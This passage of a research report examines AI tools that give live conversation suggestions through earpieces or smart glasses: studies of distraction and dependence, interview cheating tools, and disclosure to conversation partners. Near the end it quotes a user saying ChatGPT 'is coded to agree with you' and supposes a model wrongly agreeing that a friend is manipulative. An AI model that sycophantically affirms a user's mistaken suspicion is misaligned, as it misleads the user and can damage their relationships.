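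For example, a new call-centre agent might be learning to ask, before offering a solution, what the customer has already tried. The screen could show the whole question in the first week, only "What have you..." in the second, and just "Ask first" in the third. By the fourth week the screen would be blank, and the agent would have to remember to ask on hearing the customer describe the problem.

A teacher can also keep the cue the same but delay it, giving the learner a few seconds to respond alone. That works well in a lesson, but in a real conversation the other person would hear the delay as silence, so it is better used in rehearsals.

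Fading works best for a response that the teacher can define in advance, such as greeting someone or asking a certain kind of question. It is harder to use for judgement, because the right reply to a job offer or an accusation changes each time. Live suggestions also don't fade unless someone plans it, so a product that shows a full sentence at every turn gives as much help in the sixth month as on the first day.

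### Do gains from earpiece coaching last?

"Bug-in-ear" coaching, used in teacher training, closely resembles whispered suggestions. A supervisor watches a lesson, in person or by video, and speaks short cues such as "praise the effort" or "wait for an answer" into the teacher's earpiece while the teacher carries on with the class.

Studies of this coaching typically involve only a few teachers. Researchers count how often each teacher uses a particular technique, such as specific praise, before, during and after the coaching. Teachers have generally used the technique more once coaching began, and were still using it more than before coaching when observers returned, often a few weeks later. This is evidence that people can act on live cues while talking to a group and keep some of the skill afterwards. The evidence for lasting change is weaker, because long follow-ups are less common and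 teachers may behave differently when they know someone is observing them.

The cues also come from a human coach, who understands the lesson, can choose a quiet moment to speak and usually concentrates on one or two techniques. The teacher still has to decide what to say. A language model that supplies a different sentence at every turn gives its user far less practice at any one skill, so the coaching results may not apply to it. They are most relevant to systems that briefly remind users of something they are trying to learn.

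### How many hours would ordinary conversation take?

No study has established how many hours of training people need before they can read live suggestions without making an ordinary conversation worse. Even in interpreting, *Bridging traditional and AI-assisted simultaneous interpreting* (2025) notes that few studies have examined how to teach people to work with live captions. *Interpreters in the loop* tested 22 trainees at the start and in two later rounds, comparing specialist glossary software with Excel. The software improved performance, but how much it helped depended partly on how each trainee adapted to it, so there may be no single amount of training that suits everyone.

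A study could help answer this by randomly assigning people to different amounts of practice, such as none, 2 hours, 10 hours and 30 hours. Everyone would then hold conversations with and without suggestions. Researchers would time the gaps between turns, test what each person remembered of their partner's words, and count how many errors planted in the suggestions they repeated. The practice needed might well differ by skill. People might need a few hours to stop fumbling with the controls and many more to listen properly while text is on the lens, and perhaps no amount of unguided practice would reliably teach them to reject a plausible mistake.

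## Which designs reduce distraction and dependence?

A design that makes suggestions less distracting may make people more dependent on them. If a speaker hears a name through an earpiece just when they need it, they have little reason to try to remember it. Making help harder to get might encourage people to try without it first, but the extra step also lengthens the pause in the conversation.

Researchers can measure distraction while the aid is on, but they have to switch it off to measure dependence.

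### Do short answers help?

*Memoro* (Zulfikar, Chan and Maes, 2024) tested a memory aid that keeps its answers as short as possible. It stores transcripts of what the wearer has heard and speaks through a bone-conduction headset, which leaves the ears open. The wearer presses a button to ask for help in one of two modes.

In Query Mode, the wearer asks a question aloud. The language model also receives the last few words of the conversation, so the question can be brief. After saying that they bought eggs and bread, the wearer can ask "What was the third thing?" and hear "Bananas". In Queryless Mode, the wearer breaks off mid-sentence ("I have bought eggs and bread but need to buy...") and presses the button, and the model infers the question.

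Twenty people each heard detailed introductions to four fictional characters, covering their jobs, families and hobbies. After each introduction they did some maths as a distraction, then discussed the character with a researcher. They had no aid for one character, one of the two modes for another, the other mode for a third, and a baseline version for the fourth. The baseline needed a complete question and gave a full-length answer.

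| Average | No aid | Baseline | Query Mode | Queryless Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answer (characters) | – | 115.4 | 16.6 | 21.1 |
| Time spent asking | – | 3.4 s | 2.9 s | – |
| Wait for the answer to start | – | 1.4 s | 1.3 s | 2.3 s |
| Incorrect answers | – | 2.9% | 6.7% | 23.5% |
| Confidence in recall (out of 100) | 43.1 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 77.1 |
| Naturalness (out of 7) | 5.75 | 4.30 | 4.25 | 4.55 |

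Query Mode's answers were 85% shorter than the baseline's. At 150 words a minute, a baseline answer takes nearly eight seconds to hear, and a Query Mode answer takes about one. Including the time spent asking and waiting, a request takes roughly 12 seconds with the baseline, five in Query Mode and under four in Queryless Mode.

Saving this time did not make the conversation feel more natural. People rated the short answers no better than the long ones, and all three versions significantly below having no aid. Perhaps stopping to consult a device feels unnatural however briefly it speaks. Short answers also explain little of the rise in confidence, since the baseline raised it almost as much. But people found the length of the short answers much more appropriate, and one complained that a baseline answer "went on for a long time" and could not be stopped.

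Zulfikar and colleagues conclude that Memoro otherwise preserved the quality of conversation, because ratings of attention, concentration, eye contact and relaxation did not differ significantly. In a study of 20 people, the lack of significant differences is weak evidence of no harm, especially as those in concentration and eye contact narrowly missed significance. The ratings also came from the wearers, not from the person they were talking to. Wearers rated their own confidence as well, so those ratings don't show that they recalled the right details.

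Half the participants liked Queryless Mode best. It took the least effort, but its answers most needed checking, and nearly a quarter of them were wrong. One participant found it rude to question a device in the middle of a conversation. Another preferred Query Mode because the partner could tell what was happening, which is also the purpose of the "please be patient" notice in the translation tool.

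### Fewer suggestions at better moments

A system can also reduce distraction by staying silent more often. For *ProMemAssist*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built smart glasses that estimate what is in the wearer's working memory, the small store of information a person is using at that moment. The software uses a camera and microphone to list up to seven things the wearer has recently seen or heard, and scores each for recency, relevance to the current task and importance. The recency score falls to zero over 30 seconds unless the item comes up again.

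When a language model drafts a message, the software weighs its benefit against the cost of interrupting:

usefulness = (0.6 × importance + 0.4 × relevance) − (displacement cost + interference cost)

The displacement cost is the value of the item that the message would push out of memory. The interference cost is higher when the message differs in meaning from other items of the same kind, so a spoken message competes with recent speech. The system delivers a message immediately if it scores above 0.75, discards it if it scores zero or less, and otherwise holds it to score again later.

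Suppose someone is laying a table and the model drafts a reminder about extra forks. Its importance of 0.9 and relevance of 0.8 give it a benefit of 0.86. If it displaces nothing and has an interference cost of 0.1, it scores 0.76 and plays at once. If a friend has just asked how many eggs are left, the interference cost might rise to 0.4, which would lower the score to 0.46 and make the reminder wait.

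Twelve research engineers and scientists tried the system on tabletop tasks, such as laying a table and packing for a trip, rather than in conversation. During the tasks, an experimenter made relevant and irrelevant remarks. The same people also used a comparison system that had no memory model, in which a language model determined when the system spoke.

| | Memory model | Language model alone |
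|---|---|---|
| Messages delivered immediately | 130 | 332 |
| Positive responses | 32 (24.6%) | 31 (9.3%) |
| Frustration (out of 7) | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Interruption (out of 7) | 4.5 | 5.2 |

The memory model got almost the same number of positive responses with fewer than half as many messages. Of the ten ratings, only frustration differed significantly, and only narrowly, so that difference could be due to chance. People may also respond more readily to messages when they hear fewer of them. Comparing the memory model with a system that delivered equally few messages at random moments would show how much the timing contributed.

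The formula may need changing for conversation. It rates a message as less disruptive when its meaning is close to what the wearer has just heard, but Pu and colleagues acknowledge that some theories of memory predict the reverse. Meyer reviewed picture-naming experiments in which words related in meaning to the picture slowed speakers more than unrelated words did.

LlamaPIE, an earpiece assistant that Chen and colleagues built, limits how often it whispers suggestions during a conversation. A small model picks out moments when the wearer may need help, and a larger model can still withhold the suggestion. Both receive a record of earlier whispers to prevent repetition. Chen and colleagues tested several versions on recordings of 100 mock interviews. With neither the second check nor the record, the system would have whispered 530 times, and with both it would have whispered 101 times. GPT-4o,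 used as a judge, rated the smaller set more helpful, at 3.7 out of 5 compared with 3.4. A version that whispered only 28 times was rated 3.4, so reducing the number of suggestions seems to help only up to a point.

In the live trial with 15 volunteers, whispers scored 2.4 out of 5 for disruption, while consulting GPT-4o on a web page scored 4.7. The two methods differed in several ways. The whispers were very short audio messages that came unprompted, while volunteers using the web page had to make a request and usually look at a screen for longer.

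Five of the volunteers also spoke their requests to GPT-4o and heard one- to three-word answers in the headset. They still took 11.7 seconds to begin replying, compared with 4.9 seconds for whispers in the full group. They found this version even more disruptive than the web page because the other person could hear the request. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that having to ask caused more of the delay than the length of the answer or using a screen. In Memoro's Queryless Mode, the speaker stays in control but can press a button instead of asking aloud.

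### Is it better to hear a suggestion or read it?

Designers disagree about whether to use text or sound. Fujimoto chose text for ChatAR because the wearer is already listening to their conversation partner. In *WSCoach*, Zhang, Janaka and colleagues (2025) chose sound for a speech-coaching device because reading can disrupt eye contact. Yuan and colleagues describe sound as the main channel on current AI glasses, but consider a display better for complex information.

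Audio works best for short suggestions. A whispered name takes less than a second and leaves the speaker's eyes free, but a whispered sentence lasts several seconds, competes with the partner's voice, and can't be skimmed or checked again. Longer suggestions work better as text, which is easier to skip or reread, although the partner may notice the speaker reading it.

The best choice may also depend on the person. When eight adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) helped design a conversation aid, they liked that an earpiece was discreet but expected to struggle with two streams of speech. Three of them and one of the researchers preferred large, high-contrast text that they could read at a glance.

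There is little direct evidence on whether suggestions distract people less when heard or seen. Zulfikar and colleagues cite an experiment in which people controlled smart devices during a conversation. A head-mounted display scored 83 out of 100 for usability, and a voice interface scored 71. But the voice interface users had to speak commands aloud, which interrupts a conversation more than hearing one word does. A fairer test would give speakers the same three words at the same moments, through audio or on a display, and then check what they had missed.

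### Feedback about one's own use of help

Maier and colleagues tested whether people would depend less on an assistant if they could see how they were using it. In August 2026, they randomly assigned 704 participants to five groups. Everyone practised ten fraction problems and then solved six more without AI. One group never had an assistant. The other four had one that explained the method by default and gave the complete answer only when asked.

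Two of the four groups saw metacognitive feedback after each practice problem. The feedback described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding, but it did not tell them to ask for less help.

The researchers also tested a points system in one of the groups that received feedback and one of those that did not. A correct answer earned ten points if the person had used no help or only guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the complete answer.

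| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the answer | Correct in the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for an answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about 50%. The points had no significant effect on either outcome. They made people use the assistant less in general, without specifically steering them away from complete answers.

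Feedback seems to have worked by breaking the habit of asking the AI for answers. The share of people who asked for at least one answer was 38% with feedback and 39% with AI alone. But across all four groups with AI, people who had asked for one answer asked again on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it.

The evidence is promising but not strong. Maier and colleagues used preplanned one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, both main results would narrowly miss significance. The group with AI alone did not score significantly worse than the group without AI, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback prevented deskilling. People who received feedback did about as well as those who had never had AI. The test came straight after practice, so it doesn't show how long any benefit lasts.

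This experiment used typed maths problems, and its method would need changing for speech. The feedback appeared between problems, just before people decided how much help to request on the next one. A conversation has no such breaks, so the software would have to give its feedback at the end. It might then show a salesperson the message, "You read out all four suggestions about price before offering a figure of your own." The salesperson could act on feedback that specific, but might not have another negotiation for a week.

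### Does showing people how often they asked reduce reliance?

*Understood* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2025) tried something similar in live speech, with a headset for adults with ADHD that ADHD users had helped to design. Some of these adults lose their thread or get stuck on a word. When the wearer glances down at a small symbol, the headset shows a few words that could come next and keyword summaries of what both people have said. Both fade after five seconds. The symbol turns redder if the wearer drifts off topic.

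Ten adults with ADHD each had two conversations of about seven minutes with a researcher, one with the headset's help and one without. Half had the help first.

| Average | With help | Without help | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pauses | 15.6 | 18.9 | No |
| Length of each pause | 4.2 s | 6.2 s | Yes |
| Number of times off topic | 5.1 | 4.8 | No |
| Time off topic on each occasion | 34 s | 49 s | Yes |

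Understood helped people recover when they got stuck but did not clearly prevent them from getting stuck. It also shortened pauses, whereas LlamaPIE's whispers made replies slower. One likely reason is that Understood's users often asked for words when they had already stalled, so reading a suggestion added little delay.

At the end of the conversation, the headset shows how many times the user sought help, with a burst of confetti. Zhang and colleagues write that this design helps reduce reliance, but they did not measure whether it does. Each person had only one scored conversation with the aid, and the researchers did not follow anyone over time. The closest they have to evidence is one user's remark that seeing the number fall was rewarding.

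The display could even have the opposite effect, because the confetti is meant to celebrate seeking help and a user might take a high count as a success. Asking after struggling for ten seconds also adds as much to the count as asking before trying. Maier and colleagues' feedback gave people more to act on, because it explained what they had left to the assistant and what practice they had missed.

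Some participants used the word suggestions frequently. One clinician feared that people who relied on them instead of thinking for themselves could become dependent and communicate less well. Zhang and colleagues tried to discourage overuse by placing the symbol outside the direct line of sight and making the panels disappear. These features may help, but the trial did not include a version without them. The researchers also recommend withdrawing support as users improve, much as teachers do in prompt fading, but they left this to future designs.

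### Keywords or full sentences?

Keywords should cause less distraction and dependence than full sentences, because they are quicker to read and leave the speaker to build the sentence. Understood's word suggestions averaged 3.5 words. One user who couldn't think of a favourite place saw "City Park", remembered a picnic there years before, and talked about it in their own words.

Keywords can also hinder a speaker. Another user already had a word in mind but could not quite say it, and found unrelated suggestions confusing. A second-language speaker who knows what they mean but not how to say it may get a keyword and still have to work out the phrasing, which is the hardest part.

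Fujimoto limited ChatAR to short facts about the topic, partly because too much support can make people dependent. In trial conversations, the wearer and the partner shared the talking more equally when the wearer had these facts. This suggests that short facts can help a speaker contribute more without a script, but Fujimoto did not test whether the limit reduced dependence.

The interview tool ProbeAssist comes closest to a direct comparison of full questions and keywords in live speech, since interviewers used both. But the questions appeared automatically and the keywords only on request, so any difference between them could come from the format or from having to ask.

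Some designs combine keywords with full sentences. *GazeNoter* (2024) describes augmented-reality glasses for taking notes. The user first selects keywords by looking at them, and about 2.9 seconds later the system offers three sentences of up to ten words each. The user therefore chooses an idea before seeing the wording, which should leave more of the judgement with them. According to Gao and colleagues, GazeNoter's suggestions are visible only while the user touches a ring. The typing-based speech aid in *I, Robot?* offers up to 55 words and lets the user accept just the part up to a chosen word. Speakers usually have less time for these choices than note-takers and typists, because someone is waiting for them to reply.

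*ARbiter* (Méndez and Satkowski, 2025) proposes a menu of replies like those in role-playing video games, with a percentage beside each option estimating how likely it is to have the effect the speaker wants. A menu might make people less inclined to accept the first sentence they see, but three 12-word options would take an average reader about nine seconds to read. The percentages could also influence a speaker's judgement even when the model has little basis for them. Méndez and Satkowski acknowledge that nobody can always predict how a real conversation will turn out. They have not tested the concept with users.

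### Help before or after the speaker's own attempt

People who try to answer before seeing a suggestion get some practice and have their own answer to compare with it. Maier and colleagues recommend that learning assistants offer guidance or a chance to try before giving the whole answer, but their experiment did not compare this with giving the answer straight away.

They offer some indirect evidence. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked their assistant for a complete answer, and the group did not do significantly worse afterwards. In the earlier fraction experiment, 61% of users mainly asked for answers, and AI did reduce unaided performance. They also report that in Bastani's school trial, a version of the mathematics tutor that gave hints instead of answers prevented the later fall in exam performance. But other research they cite found that withholding answers can demotivate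 weaker students and make them more dependent, and that some people get round the restriction.

In live conversation, withholding help until the speaker has tried first can create a pause. LlamaPIE uses silences, measured in half-second steps, as opportunities to help, so a whisper could arrive while the wearer is still thinking. Memoro's Queryless Mode and Understood let speakers begin a sentence and ask for help only if they get stuck. This lets them try first without adding a fixed delay, provided they don't start asking out of habit. Neither study compared this approach with earlier help.

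A system can also respond after the speaker has finished, without suggesting what to say. WSCoach listens for words that the wearer wants to avoid, such as "like" or a swear word, and plays a short, sped-up spoken phrase one to two seconds after the wearer says one. The researchers compared it with a phone app that analysed recorded speech afterwards. Both reduced unwanted words in conversation, and WSCoach appeared more effective in the long run. A signal this short can correct a simple habit but could not explain what was wrong with an argument. Longer comments would have to wait until after the conversation, when a system could also use spaced review, as ChatLearn did during typed chats.

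Of the main choices, only metacognitive feedback had a test of unaided performance afterwards, and that test was not in speech.

| Design choice | Tested in live speech? | Unaided performance tested afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Short instead of long answers | Yes, with Memoro | No |
| Unasked instead of requested help | Yes, with LlamaPIE | No |
| A few words at a glance | Yes, with Understood | No |
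| A count of requests for help | Used with Understood, but its effect was not measured | No |
| Timing based on working memory | No, only in tabletop tasks | No |
| Metacognitive feedback | No, only in typed maths | Yes |
| Keywords instead of sentences | Partly, with ProbeAssist | No |
| A menu of replies | No | No |

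## When is depending on live suggestions a problem?

A speaker depends on live suggestions if they would do noticeably worse without them. Dependence is different from over-reliance. Someone with memory loss may need an earpiece to supply every neighbour's name, but they over-rely on it only when they repeat a wrong name.

Depending on live suggestions is harmful mainly when the aid may fail or be absent, when the conversation tests the speaker's own ability, when the other person assumes the words are the speaker's own, or when the speaker can't tell that a suggestion is wrong.

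### The case for depending on an aid

Bennett, Brady and Branham (2018), in *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design*, argue that nobody is really independent. People without disabilities depend on roads, electricity and eyeglasses without the stigma attached to disabled people's dependence. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), the philosopher Andy Clark similarly describes combining our own thinking with outside tools as basic human nature.

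We should probably compare a person using live suggestions with the same person unaided, not with a fluent speaker who needs no help. Some people with ADHD lose track of what they are saying halfway through a sentence, and some second-language speakers can follow a discussion but not join it, so without a suggestion they may say nothing.

Autistic users of ChatGPT make much the same case. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 social media posts about autistic people's experiences with it. One poster wanted to tell a colleague that they had already written three times and that their users were furious. ChatGPT turned this into a polite request for the colleague to take the lead. Another told ChatGPT in a typed message that they were overwhelmed at a public pool, "and it HELPED". Most of the help was with typed messages, so these accounts are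 better evidence of why people want such aids than of how well the aids work in speech.

Some users came to regret their dependence. One could no longer send an email without ChatGPT and called this the "ultimate masking". Masking is the tiring work of hiding autistic traits to fit in. An aid can help someone join a conversation by making them sound like somebody else. *AI and disabled people's independent living* (2025) also warns that AI may lead people to overvalue self-sufficiency. Other people can adapt too, by waiting a few seconds longer for an answer or not taking offence at a blunt one.

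Short suggests in *Disability Community Has Long Wrestled with 'Helpful' Technologies* that everyone could learn about AI from disabled people, who have long experience of giving and receiving assistance. That experience includes aids that failed their users.

### When the aid fails or is absent

*Depending on Independence* is a first-person account of living with assistive technology. The user's smart thermostats failed in winter, which could have been dangerous. A device for moving from wheelchair to bed worked, but it gradually weakened a physical skill the user had struggled to learn.

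Live suggestions could cause either problem. A flat battery or lost connection might leave a speaker without help mid-conversation. If their own ability had also declined, they would be worse off than before they had the aid. The autistic user who couldn't send an email without ChatGPT would have been stuck during an outage.

One reply is that people can prepare for a failure, as they do when they keep a spare pair of eyeglasses. A speaker could carry a card with key names and phrases, or ask a friend to help. Someone who could barely speak the language to begin with may be no worse off when the battery dies than before they used suggestions.

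This reply is weaker if using the aid reduces the user's skill, though the evidence for that is mixed. It also fails when the conversation can't be postponed, as in an emergency call.

Switching the tool off regularly lets people practise and find out what they can still do alone. In Understood, Zhang and colleagues try to protect users' autonomy by letting them choose what kinds of help they get and opt out at any time. But being able to opt out does less to protect the autonomy of someone who can't manage without the aid. Asking a person with permanent memory loss to practise without it could cause distress and teach them nothing.

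### When the conversation tests the speaker's own ability

Job interviews are the best-documented example. Belshaw, in *Cheat on everything?*, quotes a TechCrunch report on the start-up Cluely. Its co-founder, Lee, said Columbia University suspended him after he and a partner built Interview Coder, a tool for cheating in software engineering interviews. Cluely then offered help with interviews, exams and sales calls through a browser window hidden from the interviewer. It had raised $5.3 million by April 2025 (Morris, 2025, *Columbia student, who was suspended over his AI job interview cheating tool*).

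Some employers end the interview if a candidate uses AI without permission. Chris Morrow, who runs a Manchester recruitment agency, does so when his staff detect it, according to Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026). He looks for a delay, a filler phrase such as "That's a good question", and a sudden switch to very formal language. Other employers try to prevent the problem by explaining their rules. The Institute of Student Employers, which surveys graduate recruiters in the UK, found that 82% of employers now give candidates guidance on acceptable AI use, up from 55% in 2025 (ISE, 2026).

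There is no reliable figure for how many candidates use hidden suggestions. The careers publisher Prospects Luminate reports a survey of students, and the human resources association SHRM quotes an analysis by Fabric, a company with an AI interview platform. Neither of these studies measured the use of hidden suggestions directly, and neither did the ISE survey.

| Who reported it | Result | What it doesn't tell us |
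|---|---|---|
| Employers, 2026 (ISE) | 92% suspected or confirmed misconduct in recruitment, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024 | How much of it happened in interviews |
| Employers, same survey (Tech Times UK) | 66% had at least one case of a graduate misusing AI in an interview | How many candidates did so |
| Students, 2025 (Prospects Luminate) | One in ten used AI in online tests or interviews | How many used it in interviews, or didn't admit it |
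| Fabric, July 2025 to January 2026 (SHRM) | 38.5% of candidates in nearly 20,000 interviews showed signs of cheating | How many actually cheated |

The 66% figure is easy to misread. If every employer interviews the same number of candidates and notices every case, then:

share of employers with at least one case = 1 − (1 − share of candidates using AI)^(candidates interviewed)

If each employer interviews 100 candidates and 1% of candidates use AI, about 63% of employers (1 − 0.99^100) would interview at least one who does. The true share of candidates could be much higher, because employers presumably miss some cases, but a figure of 66% doesn't mean that many candidates cheat.

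The signs Morrow describes are also unreliable. A nervous candidate may pause, and someone speaking a second language may sound formal. Cawley (2026), in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they thought were AI. Wrongly suspecting a candidate of reading AI suggestions is a different mistake, but it can also lead a recruiter to reject an honest candidate.

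Cluely's defence was that people had once called calculators and spellcheck cheating too. This argument has some merit. If a salesperson will have live suggestions on every call, an interview without them may be a poor guide to how well they will do the job. Rumage (2026) reports in *Is Using AI in a Job Interview Cheating?* that technology companies are divided over whether to allow AI in coding tests, but that most recruiters disapprove of it in traditional interviews.

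An examiner who allows calculators can set harder questions to account for them, but an interviewer who doesn't know that a candidate is reading AI suggestions in a hidden window may credit the candidate with knowledge they lack. Stephen Isherwood, chief executive of the Institute of Student Employers, warns that candidates who misrepresent themselves "could end up doing the wrong job".

Disclosure works better in a job interview than in most conversations, because the employer can decide what the interview needs to test. A candidate with ADHD might ask to use brief word cues when applying for a job where finding words quickly matters little. This fails if the employer refuses out of suspicion, or if the candidate doesn't want to reveal a disability before getting an offer.

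A court wants to know what a witness remembers, so telling the judge about live suggestions would not make them acceptable. Laimonas Jakstys gave evidence to the High Court in London in January 2026 while wearing smart glasses connected to his phone. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that he often paused before answering through an interpreter. The opposing lawyer and the interpreter then heard interference near him. After he took the glasses off at the court's request, a voice started coming from his phone.

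Jakstys denied using the glasses for help and said his calls were to a taxi driver, according to Legal Futures' *High Court*. The judge did not believe him and rejected all of his evidence, HSF Kramer (2026) reports. The coach was a person, not an AI system, but answers from a model would have defeated the purpose of his testimony in the same way.

### When the other person takes the words as the speaker's own

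People draw conclusions from what they hear in private conversation, even though they don't usually set out to test each other. In Tom's Guide's *I zoned out and stopped listening to my fiancée*, a writer with ADHD describes a late-night phone call in which he stopped listening for several minutes while his fiancée told him about flight cancellations after a snowstorm in New York. When she paused for a reaction, he read a summary on his Even Realities G2 glasses, sympathised about the snow, and asked whether someone called Tony had replied to her message. "She felt heard, and I felt relieved," he writes.

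He retells the story in Tom's Guide's *I grilled Even Realities’ CEO on the dystopian ethics*. In this version, his attention slips for only a few seconds, and his partner, now his wife, asks him what she last said. Both versions come only from him, and neither includes his partner's view.

He relied on the glasses for memory, which is usually the least troubling thing to offload, and composed the reply himself. But he had not been listening, and his partner took the reply as evidence that he had.

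Will Wang, the chief executive of Even Realities, replied that a well-designed display can keep people focused on the physical world when they would otherwise look down at a phone. He calls this "undisturbed connection" and says users stay in control, for example by choosing when they get AI cues. The writer was partly persuaded. He admitted that the glasses had enabled his bad behaviour but preferred them to a device that would distract him from his wife entirely.

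Wang's argument addresses distraction by the device, but this wearer had stopped listening before he looked at the lens, and the glasses helped him hide it. The wearer also decides whether to switch off the cues, and a partner who doesn't know about them can't ask for that. Gao and colleagues cite a small study of augmented-reality face filters, which could also benefit the wearer without giving the partner control.

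Research on written messages suggests how partners might react if they found out about the AI's help. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) summarises work by Ong and colleagues, which found that people rate sympathetic messages from AI more highly and feel more heard, but rate the same messages lower once they learn of the AI's role. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 261 people judged writers as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable after learning that AI had helped. Ratings fell most for personal writing. One reader of a letter of encouragement that was 30% AI-written had wanted "some words of encouragement in their own voice".

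*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) offers a plausible reason why people seem less warm when AI helps them write. When someone apologises without help, the effort of finding the words suggests that they mean it. With AI assistance, the recipient can't tell whether the sender feels sorry or merely knows that an apology is due. Senders seemed less warm even when a label confirmed that AI had helped, so the problem isn't only that people dislike being unsure whether it did.

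Most participants interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), however, saw another person's use of AI advice as a sign of effort. One was touched almost to tears when she discovered that her mother had asked AI how to communicate with her. But all the participants had used AI for such advice themselves, which probably made them more sympathetic. A parent who asks how to approach her daughter also has more left to do herself than someone who reads out a sentence AI has written.

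Romantic partners seem less forgiving of AI help. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) examined accounts of AI-assisted romantic messages and found far more negative than positive reactions when the AI use was disclosed. Reactions seemed to depend on whether the partner saw using AI as a sign of care or thought the sender should have found the words themselves. People may be more likely to write about a bad reaction than a good one, so reactions in ordinary relationships could be less negative overall.

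All of this research concerns messages or advice, not people reading live suggestions aloud. The closest evidence from speech is more encouraging, since most native speakers accepted the translation tool that displayed a "please be patient" notice. But the tool helped its users only with wording, and a partner might accept that in a game and still object to an apology that a tool suggested.

The obvious remedy is to tell the other person. Fujimoto suggests asking their permission before using an aid such as ChatAR, partly because they could otherwise form a false picture of the user's knowledge and values over time. But speakers have a reason to hide the aid if disclosing it makes them seem less caring or competent. Respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) feared that a simple AI label would make people think they had done no work, and some preferred to explain how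 they had used AI.

A short explanation could work in conversation too. "My glasses remind me of people's names" is much more informative than "I'm using AI", and few people would probably object to it. It is much harder to find an acceptable way to tell someone that AI wrote your apology. Admitting it avoids deceiving them but may also remove most of the apology's value, so the speaker would do better to switch the tool off and apologise without help, even if clumsily.

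### When the speaker can't tell that a suggestion is wrong

The Tom's Guide writer could not check the summary on his glasses, because he had missed the story it summarised. If the software had confused Tony with someone else, the writer would have asked about the wrong person. Anyone who uses an aid to fill a gap in their knowledge has the same difficulty. A person who has forgotten a neighbour's name may not notice when the lens shows the wrong one.

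People are often right to rely on interpreters and doctors whose work they can't check. In conversation, the other person can also catch some mistakes. A neighbour will usually correct a wrong name, and this is easier if the wearer has mentioned the glasses, because the neighbour will know that the mistake came from them.

That safeguard is weaker when the suggestion is about the other person's motives. One autistic user in Ma and colleagues' study turned to ChatGPT when they suspected manipulation, "to help me distinguish reality from distortion". Another warned that ChatGPT "is coded to agree with you". If a model wrongly agrees that a friend is being manipulative, the user may stop trusting the friend, even though only the friend could explain what they meant.

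The other person may also gain from the mistake. A landlord has little reason to correct a tenant whose glasses wrongly show a rent increase as below the market rate. Being able to switch the glasses off doesn't help, because the tenant has no reason to doubt the suggestion. The tenant would do better to delay whenever they can't check a claim, and to look up local rents before agreeing.
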